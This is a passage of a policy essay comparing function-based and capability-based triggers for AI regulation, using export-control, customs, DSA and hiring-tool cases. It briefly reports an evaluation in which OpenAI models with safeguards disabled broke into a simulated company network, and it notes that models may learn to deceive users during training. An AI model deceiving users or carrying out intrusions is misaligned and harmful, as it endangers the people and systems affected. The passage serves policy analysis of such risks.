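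The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings similar cases on behalf of customers. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

These sellers evidently thought the AI label was worth money, which makes m larger for anyone who gives it up. If the company with the applicant ranker would lose 300,000 in sales by dropping its AI claims, instead of 50,000, relabelling would cost 470,000 at p = 5%. The company would then do better to comply, even with little chance of getting caught.

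These cases are only loosely comparable to sellers avoiding AI rules. They involved overstating AI to investors and customers who wanted it, whereas a seller avoiding a rule would understate it to a regulator. But they do show how much a product's label can differ from its technology. On the prosecutors' account, a rule that relied only on Nate's marketing would have regulated a call centre as an AI product.

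A firm can also face both incentives at once, and describe the same software as advanced AI to investors and as simple statistics to a regulator. In that case, the regulator should compare the firm's claims with its investor presentation. The SEC may take an interest too. In October 2026, Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that the agency's enforcement chief was also watching for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly.

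Enforcement can also loosen, which lowers p. The lawyer Krawiec noted that in December 2025 the FTC set aside a final order against the AI company Rytr as part of a change in its approach to AI.

### Chips built to fit under an export limit

AI chips are a much closer parallel to capability thresholds. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made an equivalent version of its newer H100, called the H800.

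The slower links made it harder to train a large model across many chips, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year after the first rule, BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and set new limits that covered both the A800 and the H800. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip. Without that measure, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the speed limit.

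Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the new limits too. The H20 scored 2,368 on BIS's measure of processing performance, just below the 2,400 at which a limit for data-centre chips began. It was far slower than the H100 at arithmetic but could read its memory faster, which helps when running a trained model. In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, though they later let sales resume.

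The 2023 rule also depended partly on a chip's intended purpose. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres escaped the main controls if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored above that, so Nvidia sold a version for China with 11% fewer processing cores. Gaming cards that score below 4,800 can still run AI models, and a buyer can put many of them in one building.

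In the model, pF was close to zero because Nvidia changed the chips openly and could legally sell the altered versions. C was very large because it included the sales to China that the rule would have blocked. Even an expensive redesign paid for itself, although the A800 stayed outside the controls for only about a year.

An AI developer facing a threshold of 10^26 training operations might do the same. But officials can measure a chip's speed, and only a few companies make such chips, whereas outsiders usually can't check how many operations a developer used in training. So besides designing a model to stay under the threshold, a developer could misreport its total, and would find that easier than Nvidia would find misreporting a chip's speed.

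### Vans with temporary seats

Customs law has dealt with altered products for far longer, because the duty on a product can depend on small details. Between 2009 and 2013, Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey into the US, where the duty was 2.5% on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vans. It put cheap rear seats in vans meant for cargo, declared the vans as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats after clearing customs. On a hypothetical $20,000 van, the lower rate would save $4,500 in duty.

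A trade court accepted in 2017 that Ford's vans were passenger vehicles, but an appeals court ruled in 2019 that they were cargo vehicles. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims, without admitting liability.

Other importers have won in court after changing or classifying products to lower their duty. In *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881), the US Supreme Court considered sugar that refiners had made darker because the duty depended on colour. It held that customs officers had to apply the colour test Congress had written, and that there was no fraud if the importer declared the goods truthfully and left them open to inspection. In 2003 the toy company Toy Biz persuaded the trade court that its X-Men figures were toys representing non-human creatures, which carried a 6.8% duty, rather than dolls, which carried a 12% duty. Toy Biz didn't need to alter the figures,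 because the legal categories were unclear about human-like characters with features such as claws.

AI products present the same mixture of evasion, honest redesign and uncertainty. An employer that appoints a human reviewer before an audit and then stops consulting them is evading the rule, much as Ford did with seats that lasted only as long as the inspection. A boiler maker that fits an independent cut-off, so that a failure of the AI can no longer hurt anyone, has made an honest redesign, and it would be perverse to punish it for saving money. The maker of a CV summariser may be unable to tell whether its product is covered. If it writes down its reasons and shows them to the authority, p becomes the chance that the authority disagrees, and a penalty of 3 million for a reasonable mistake would mostly frighten careful firms.

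Some cases are harder to classify. Nvidia was as open as the sugar refiners, but its A800 chip largely defeated the purpose of the rule. It's fairer to blame the people who chose the measure than the company that met it.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) measured evasion of customs duties by comparing Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of the same goods arriving. The gap grew by about 3% for each extra percentage point of tax, and part of the gap came from importers declaring goods as similar products with lower rates.

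No one has measured how often sellers relabel, bundle or split products to avoid AI rules. Most of the EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there has been little to evade, and US agencies don't report which purchases they treat as common commercial products. The New York City studies of missing audits come closest, but they can't distinguish employers that avoided the law from those it never covered. Fisman and Wei had two independent records of each shipment to compare, but for most AI products the only record is the seller's.

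### ChatGPT's search feature

A regulated function inside a larger service can raise these problems even if the provider isn't trying to avoid the rules. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places duties on online platforms and search engines, and extra duties on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT answers many questions from what the model learned in training, but it can also search the web.

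OpenAI confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that it publishes a user count for the search features only, according to PYMNTS. Search Engine Land reported that this count was 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. By October 2025 it was about 120 million.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains in two sentences that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web, and is therefore "a hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being. The Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November, lists ChatGPT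 as having 159.1 million users and marks the text of the decision as not yet available (European Commission). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since reported 185.6 million users of the search features for the six months to September.

Nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can therefore be sure how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that most conversations fall outside it. For instance, a request for the names of local candidates should come under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the decision doesn't separate search from chat. They also argue that chat could be a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess even if only search is designated.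 The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore considers the question open.

Earlier designations leave the question open. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. A decision can therefore name a whole service and still leave part of it out. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences, which it distinguished from private messaging (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

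Search is harder to separate from chat in ChatGPT than broadcasts are from private messages, because the same model decides whether to search, reads the results and writes the answer. Assessing the risks of its search results without assessing how the model presents them would be strange. The argument for including the chat function therefore seems stronger, at least for conversations that include a search, though it is weaker for those that don't. The lawyer Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that only some features are strictly search, and that calling the rest search would distort the term.

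If the duties apply only to search, OpenAI could reduce what they cover by having the model answer more questions from memory. There is no evidence that it has done this, and the growing number of search users suggests the opposite. OpenAI would also lose sales by doing so, because people want current answers.

A service closer to 45 million users might avoid designation through how it counts them. Companies supply their own figures (PPC Land, 2026), and a company that counts only one feature has to decide which users belong to it. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, tried to divide its users this way. It sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform. The European Commission now lists 74.5 million monthly users for Zalando's retail side and 26.8 million for third-party content, which would be too few on its own. But in September 2025 the EU's General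 Court upheld Zalando's designation. Zalando hadn't been able to show which of its more than 83 million users had seen other sellers' content, so the Commission could count them all. Zalando said it would appeal.

Bundling can also bring a feature under the DSA. Because the social network X was already a very large platform, the Commission was able to open an investigation covering its chatbot, Grok, in January 2026 without designating Grok as a search engine. But a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's model doesn't automatically take on ChatGPT's status, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. A shopping app could use the same model to answer the same election question as ChatGPT, and the extra duties wouldn't apply to the app.

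### Comparing the countermeasures

Lawmakers and regulators have four main ways to make these moves less attractive.

| Countermeasure | Works best against | What the authority has to establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge linked parts together | Splitting | Where the data goes and what the parts do jointly | Parts that different companies sell and a customer connects |
| Test a component as if sold alone | Bundling | Whether the component would be covered by itself | Components that are harmless alone |
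| Read marketing against disclaimers | Relabelling | What the seller tells customers | Private sales talks, and uses customers already know about |
| Register exemptions | Weak claims to an exemption | Whether the seller's stated grounds are true | Sellers that never claim an exemption |

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI assess linked modules together. A seller can still avoid coverage by actually disconnecting them, but r then becomes the cost of rebuilding the product rather than rewriting its brochure. If rebuilding the applicant tool cost 250,000 instead of 20,000, leaving would cost 450,000 at p = 5% and wouldn't save money. The drawback of assessing modules together is that harmless ones, such as the CV parser, take on the same duties. Zalando's case suggests a useful addition to the rule. The provider would have to prove that it can separate the parts, and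 everything would be counted together if it can't.

The US encryption rules test some built-in components as if they were sold alone. If the purchasing memo M-25-22 had such a test, a vendor would gain nothing by bundling an AI assistant into a suite, because the assistant would be treated as if it were sold separately, and C, the cost avoided, would be zero. This test would be the most complete answer to bundling, but on its own it would cover many products with trivial AI inside. The encryption rules limit their test by excluding encryption that only supports a product's main function. That limit would suit AI badly, because it would exempt a word processor's drafting assistant whatever people used it for.

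Checking a seller's marketing against its disclaimers takes an authority the least work of the four measures, because most of the evidence is on the seller's website. It mainly raises m, because a seller that wants its exclusion of recruitment to hold has to stop advertising to recruiters. If that cost the company 250,000 in sales instead of 50,000, relabelling would cost 420,000 and no longer pay. The measure has little effect once a product is well known, because personnel officers already know that a general assistant can compare CVs.

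A register gives the authority a list of claims to check, which raises p only if the authority checks them. In the worked example, raising p from 5% to 15% is enough to change the seller's decision.

An authority needs a second source of information to find sellers that never register, as Fisman and Wei had in Hong Kong's records. Employers' privacy notices, public contracts and job advertisements sometimes name the software that screens applicants. An authority could compare those names with the register and start with the products that appear in only one.

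## Whether function or capability tracks risk better

Suppose a vendor's office suite includes an AI assistant that drafts text, ranks job applications and holds personal conversations that it remembers. The vendor advertises the drafting and ranking but doesn't mention or prevent the personal conversations. It licenses the model from a laboratory that trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations. Some employers that use the suite reject most applicants based on the ranking alone.

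### One suite under every rule

| Rule | Result | A change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's purchasing memo, M-25-22 | Possibly excepted | Customers come to use the suite mainly for its AI |
| GSA's contract clause | Applies if government data passes through the assistant | The agency switches the assistant off |
| OMB's memo on AI use, M-25-21 | Ranking is high-impact if an agency hires by it | Officials stop relying on the ranking |
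| US encryption controls | Same with or without the assistant | The vendor changes the suite's encryption |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Default class, if customers install the suite | The suite becomes mainly a browser or another listed product |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Not high-risk | Lawmakers add a law on office software to Annex I |
| EU AI Act, listed uses | Assistant is high-risk | The vendor drops ranking and excludes it in all its documents |
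| US medical device law | Not a device | The vendor promotes the assistant for diagnosing illness |
| New York City, Colorado and California rules on decisions | Apply to the ranking, though less certainly in California | Recruiters read every application and give the ranking almost no weight |
| California's first companion chatbot law | Probably applies | The vendor confines the assistant to office work |
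| New York's 2025 companion law | Probably doesn't apply | The assistant starts asking users about their feelings |
| EU, California and New York rules on powerful models | Apply to the model, not the suite | The laboratory supplies a model below the thresholds |

The results differ because the rules depend on different facts. If the vendor drops the ranking, the suite falls outside the EU's high-risk category and the three sets of hiring rules, but California's chatbot law and the rules on powerful models still apply. If the vendor keeps the ranking and switches to a small model, only the last row changes, although applicants may get worse rankings.

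Some of these differences make sense. The Cyber Resilience Act is about attackers, so an unfair ranking need not count as important under it. Other differences are harder to defend because the rules address the same harm. California and New York targeted much the same chatbots, yet this assistant probably falls under only one of the two laws.

Capability-based rules also differ from each other. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the EU's computation threshold with Korea's, which is higher. A model trained with an amount of computation between the two counts as having systemic risk under EU law but falls outside the class that Korea's threshold defines.

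### Counting both kinds of error

A test tracks risk well if it misses few harmful products and burdens few harmless ones. A harmful product here is one that, if unregulated, would cause the harm lawmakers want to reduce. Schuett traces the two requirements to different legal principles. An over-inclusive law violates proportionality because it does more than its aim requires, and an under-inclusive one is less effective.

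Suppose there are 1,000 products, of which 50 are harmful, and lawmakers can choose between two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | 100 | 400 |
| Harmful products caught | 20 | 45 |
| Harmful products missed | 30 | 5 |
| Harmless products burdened | 80 | 355 |
| Harmful share of the products covered | 20% | 11% |

Test B covers 25 more harmful products than test A, but also 275 more harmless ones. Let M be the average loss from missing a harmful product and N the loss from covering a harmless one. The total loss is 30M + 80N under test A and 5M + 355N under test B. Test B is therefore better only if 25M is more than 275N, which means M must be more than 11 times N.

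If the duties cost each firm 400,000, a miss would have to cost more than 4.4 million to justify a broad test. If the only duty is a notice that costs 10,000, the figure falls to 110,000. A broad test is therefore much easier to justify when the duties are light, so lawmakers can't sensibly choose a test without knowing which duties will follow from it.

The calculation assumes that covering a harmful product prevents all its harm. If the duties prevent only half, the ratio doubles to 22. Averages can also make rare disasters easy to overlook. A product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 million, even though it will probably never hurt anyone. People who worry mainly about such products have good reason to accept rules that cover many products needlessly.

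The two tests in the example don't represent all function tests or all capability tests, because lawmakers can draw either kind broadly or narrowly. Nobody has counts like the example's for the actual rules. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), even the EU's risk classes rest on an abstract assessment by lawmakers and the Commission, and providers and deployers are left to do part of the concrete assessment.

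The closest thing to a direct comparison is a scorecard by Schuett, who admits that the scoring is subjective. Definitions based on applications, such as facial recognition, pass the test for over-inclusion but fail the one for under-inclusion, because systems with the same application can carry different risks. Definitions based on capabilities fail both tests. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot needs much regulation. Capability-based definitions do better on flexibility, because new applications will keep appearing. The comparison is rough because Schuett counts making decisions without human involvement as a capability, and that depends on how people set up the software as well as on what it can do.

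### The case for function and purpose

The main argument for function is that harm depends on context. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The first use raises questions about suitable content, the second about invented facts and client confidentiality, and the third about security flaws. A rule based on the model itself can't account for these differences and has to rely on technical properties such as size. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

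In *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), the legal scholars Casey and Lemley similarly argue, in a passage that Schuett quotes, that the law needs "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" and doesn't need to decide whether a partly automated car is a robot.

A rule based on function can also set specific duties. The vendor of an applicant ranker can check how often the software selects women and men, and an outside auditor can repeat the check. Wang and colleagues explain that this works because a system built for one task has an obvious target to test, a limited range of inputs, and results that other people can reproduce. A general model has none of these, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that don't resemble what people do with the model.

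Firms can also, in principle, know their status in advance. A vendor that plans to sell an applicant ranker can find that use in Annex III before writing any code. But this advantage depends on a fixed list, and not everyone who favours function wants one. Where the law must tell robots from other things, Casey and Lemley would have it decide case by case, using six functional criteria, and they think courts are generally better placed to do this than legislators. If the law needs definitions, they want regulators to write them and keep them short-term. They report that lawmakers have already written definitions for one target that inadvertently affected others. Their approach would fit unusual products better, but the ranker's vendor might learn its status from a judge after selling the product.

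The certainty is also lower when a product is general-purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the provider of an AI agent has to ask what deployers will use it for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. The vendor of the office suite can answer that for ranking, which it advertises, but can only guess what people will use the assistant to talk about.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules on use can burden more people than rules on models. They discuss HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and larger business users of AI that made certain decisions about consumers. The bill's definition of a decision included anything with a material effect on access to a job. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading,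 an employer might have needed an assessment to draft a job description with a language model, or to post the vacancy on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees it.

That would have brought the suite's drafting feature under the bill along with its ranking, so a test based on use can cover far too much. But the problem comes mostly from how the bill defined a decision. A shorter list of uses, such as selecting staff, would avoid most of the excess coverage.

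Ball and Ramakrishnan's more serious objection is that some risks arise during training, such as a model learning to deceive its users. An employer that licenses an office suite has little chance of detecting this, so it couldn't carry out a duty placed on it. They add that legislators can't foresee what people will do with increasingly general models, so any list of uses will have gaps.

### The case for capability

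People use general systems for things the seller never mentioned. A seller can usually rewrite a label for less than it costs to comply, but the new label doesn't change what the model can do. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's general models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in, but the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the models in an ordinary product.

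A laboratory could license a model like that to the suite's vendor. Under a purpose test, the suite would then be classed as software for writing letters and ranking applicants, and that purpose would give no one a reason to check how well the safeguards worked.

A capability test can also apply before anyone has used the model, which matters most for irreversible harm. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count early measurement among six useful features of training computation, though they consider its correlation with a model's abilities and risks the most important. They also argue that using less computation with the same methods generally makes a model less capable, so a developer can't easily avoid the rule and keep the ability. A developer could more easily adjust a model's score on a particular test. They suggest that companies that rent out computing power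 could verify the amount used without seeing the model's design, which would help because outsiders usually can't check it.

Heim and Koessler call computation a very crude proxy for risk because the connection between the two weakens at each step. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more abilities, and more abilities tend to mean more risk. In a made-up example where each step has a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connects computation to risk, the correlation between the two is only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

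Training computation may be becoming a worse proxy for capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which each increase in scale brings a smaller gain, so the lead of the largest models over cheaper ones shrinks. If that is right, a computation threshold will become worse at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. *Beyond Training* still describes such thresholds as a useful first screen.

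Wang and colleagues also worry that firms will switch techniques. They compare AI with genetically modified crops. EU law targeted plants altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead obtained commercially useful traits by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered.

This comparison is a good argument against a computation threshold, which depends on how a developer made the model. It is a weaker argument against directly testing what the model can do, because a model that can break into networks fails a hacking test regardless of how its developer trained it.

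Ball and Ramakrishnan point out a different problem with direct tests. If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Society currently relies on those developers for much of what it knows about dangerous abilities. The incentive to avoid testing is weaker if another criterion, such as the amount of computation used, already obliges the developer to test.

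### A biology model outside the capability rules

Capability rules can also miss a capable model if it fails a condition that comes before the capability test. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. They judge that access to ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

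The EU's duties for models with systemic risk appear not to cover ESM3. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, and ESM3 works with information about proteins instead of the language or images that the European Commission's guidelines use to identify such models. Yet Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models as having systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Lawmakers evidently considered models like ESM3 when they wrote the criteria, but the definition of a general-purpose model may exclude it before the criteria apply.

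Qureshi and colleagues also state that the smallest version, which anyone can download, used 1.07 × 10^24 training operations, well above the 10^23 in the guidelines. That figure is doubtful, because the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens. The reported figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version falls below the guidelines' computation threshold and also fails their language criterion, although it is the version that a malicious user could run without the developer's filters.

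The case is therefore stronger evidence against the generality condition and the computation figure than against testing capability. A test of whether a model helps people design dangerous proteins could cover ESM3, if biologists could agree on how to run it.

### Regulating the firm instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover large AI developers than models or uses. Their example is a law covering any firm spending more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI. Such a firm might have to report regularly on new abilities it finds in any of its systems, so nobody would need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The law could also cover risks that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging the firm's security.

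They compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A developer might try to evade the rule by dividing its spending among several companies, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Evasion would also be fairly easy to notice, because so few firms spend that much.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that a spending threshold will cover too few firms. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, the threshold will miss many of the firms that have them. For example, a firm that specializes in protein design could spend far less than $1 billion. They admit that they have no very good answer to this problem.

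For the office suite, their trigger would probably cover the laboratory but not a vendor that only licenses the model, and it wouldn't cover the ranking. They leave out narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and don't argue that their approach should be the only one. Their proposal is therefore much more an alternative to computation thresholds than to rules on hiring or benefits.

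### A scoring tool that denies benefits

Suppose a benefits office scores claims using a formula with points for income, savings, age and household size, and automatically refuses any claim below 50. The formula mistakenly counts a disability payment as ordinary income. If the office handles 200,000 claims a year and the mistake changes the result for 1% of them, it wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year.

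The tool has almost no capability in the sense that matters to rules on powerful models. A person wrote its formula, so no computation was used to train it. It is harmful because the office has the power to withhold money and nobody checks the refusals. A more capable system might do less harm if it read the whole file and noticed what the payment was for. Ranking the two systems by capability would then rate the less harmful one as riskier.

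Heim and Koessler argue that lawmakers should address discrimination in education, hiring and public services partly through rules on how people apply AI, and that computation thresholds usually make no sense for such rules.

A purpose test can also miss a tool that decides who gets public benefits. The EU AI Act lists that use as high-risk, but a fixed formula written by hand probably isn't an AI system, so it can't be high-risk under the Act. A test based on the tool's role in the decision would catch it most reliably, as long as lawmakers didn't also require the tool to be AI.

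### Separate duties for the model and the product

Lawmakers can use both kinds of trigger, for example by basing duties for the model on its capability and duties for the product on its use. For the office suite, the laboratory would test the model for help with cyberattacks and protect it from theft. The vendor would check the ranking for unfair differences between groups, and the employer would tell applicants about the ranking. Each would mostly have the information its duties require. The EU AI Act already works broadly like this.

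Scholars on both sides are closer to this design than their starting points suggest. Wang and colleagues would allow technical triggers under three conditions. Rules on use and consequences must be demonstrably impractical for the risk, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. Help with serious cyberattacks plausibly meets all three, since attackers won't obey a rule about use. Unfair ranking of job applicants fails the first, because several governments already regulate hiring tools by use. Wang and colleagues also suggest that requiring filters on image generators might qualify, which would resemble the EU's new ban on systems that make intimate images. The two sides still disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to justify each technical trigger, while Heim and Koessler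 would keep a computation threshold in place as a standing filter.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, argues that many sectors regulate a product at several stages of its life. Electricity, for example, which people often compare to AI, is a highly regulated industry. The study is responding to the common objection that governments should regulate the uses of a technology but not the technology itself.

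A second stage can reduce the cost of a broad test. Heim and Koessler would use computation as a filter to pick which models need a closer look, then base most safety measures on what that closer look finds. Suppose test B in the earlier example triggers only a short check, which costs a tenth as much as the full duties. After the check, the full duties apply to 40 of the 45 harmful products and 80 of the 355 harmless ones.

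Compared with test A, this design misses 20 fewer harmful products. The full duties fall on 80 harmless products either way, so the only extra burden on harmless products is the check itself, which is equivalent to 35.5 needless inclusions (355 × 0.1). The design is better than test A if a miss does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a needless inclusion, whereas test B alone needed a ratio of 11. This advantage depends on a good check. If the check kept only 25 of the harmful products, the ratio would be 7.1.

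Coverage also depends on how lawmakers combine the triggers. Schuett recommends using several elements together, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and are used in law enforcement. A system must meet every condition to be covered, which reduces over-inclusion, but each added condition is another way for a harmful system to fall outside the rule. Separate duties for the model and the product avoid this, because a system that doesn't meet one test can still have duties under the other.

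Both approaches could still miss some risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe systems in which dozens of small models work together, each below any computation threshold. They also imagine a developer that pairs a capable agent with a weaker model that holds dangerous biological data. Because the danger comes from the combination, a rule that tests one model at a time could miss it. A rule based on a list of uses could also miss it if the developer sells the combined system as office software.

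Dividing the duties can also make it harder to assign blame. Under US product liability law, a component's supplier is generally liable only if the component is defective or the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into the product. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule assumes people can still tell the component from the rest of the product. Once a vendor has fine-tuned a model and built it into a suite, a court may struggle to tell whether an unfair ranking came from the laboratory's training or the vendor's changes.

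The assistant's personal conversations are the hardest part of the suite to classify under this design. The vendor never advertised them, so a strict test of stated purpose would miss them. A small model can keep a lonely person company, so a computation threshold would miss many similar products. Coverage under California's chatbot law at least depends on what the finished product can do. To determine that, someone would have to test the assistant itself over long conversations, including how it responds when a user tries to leave or mentions self-harm.
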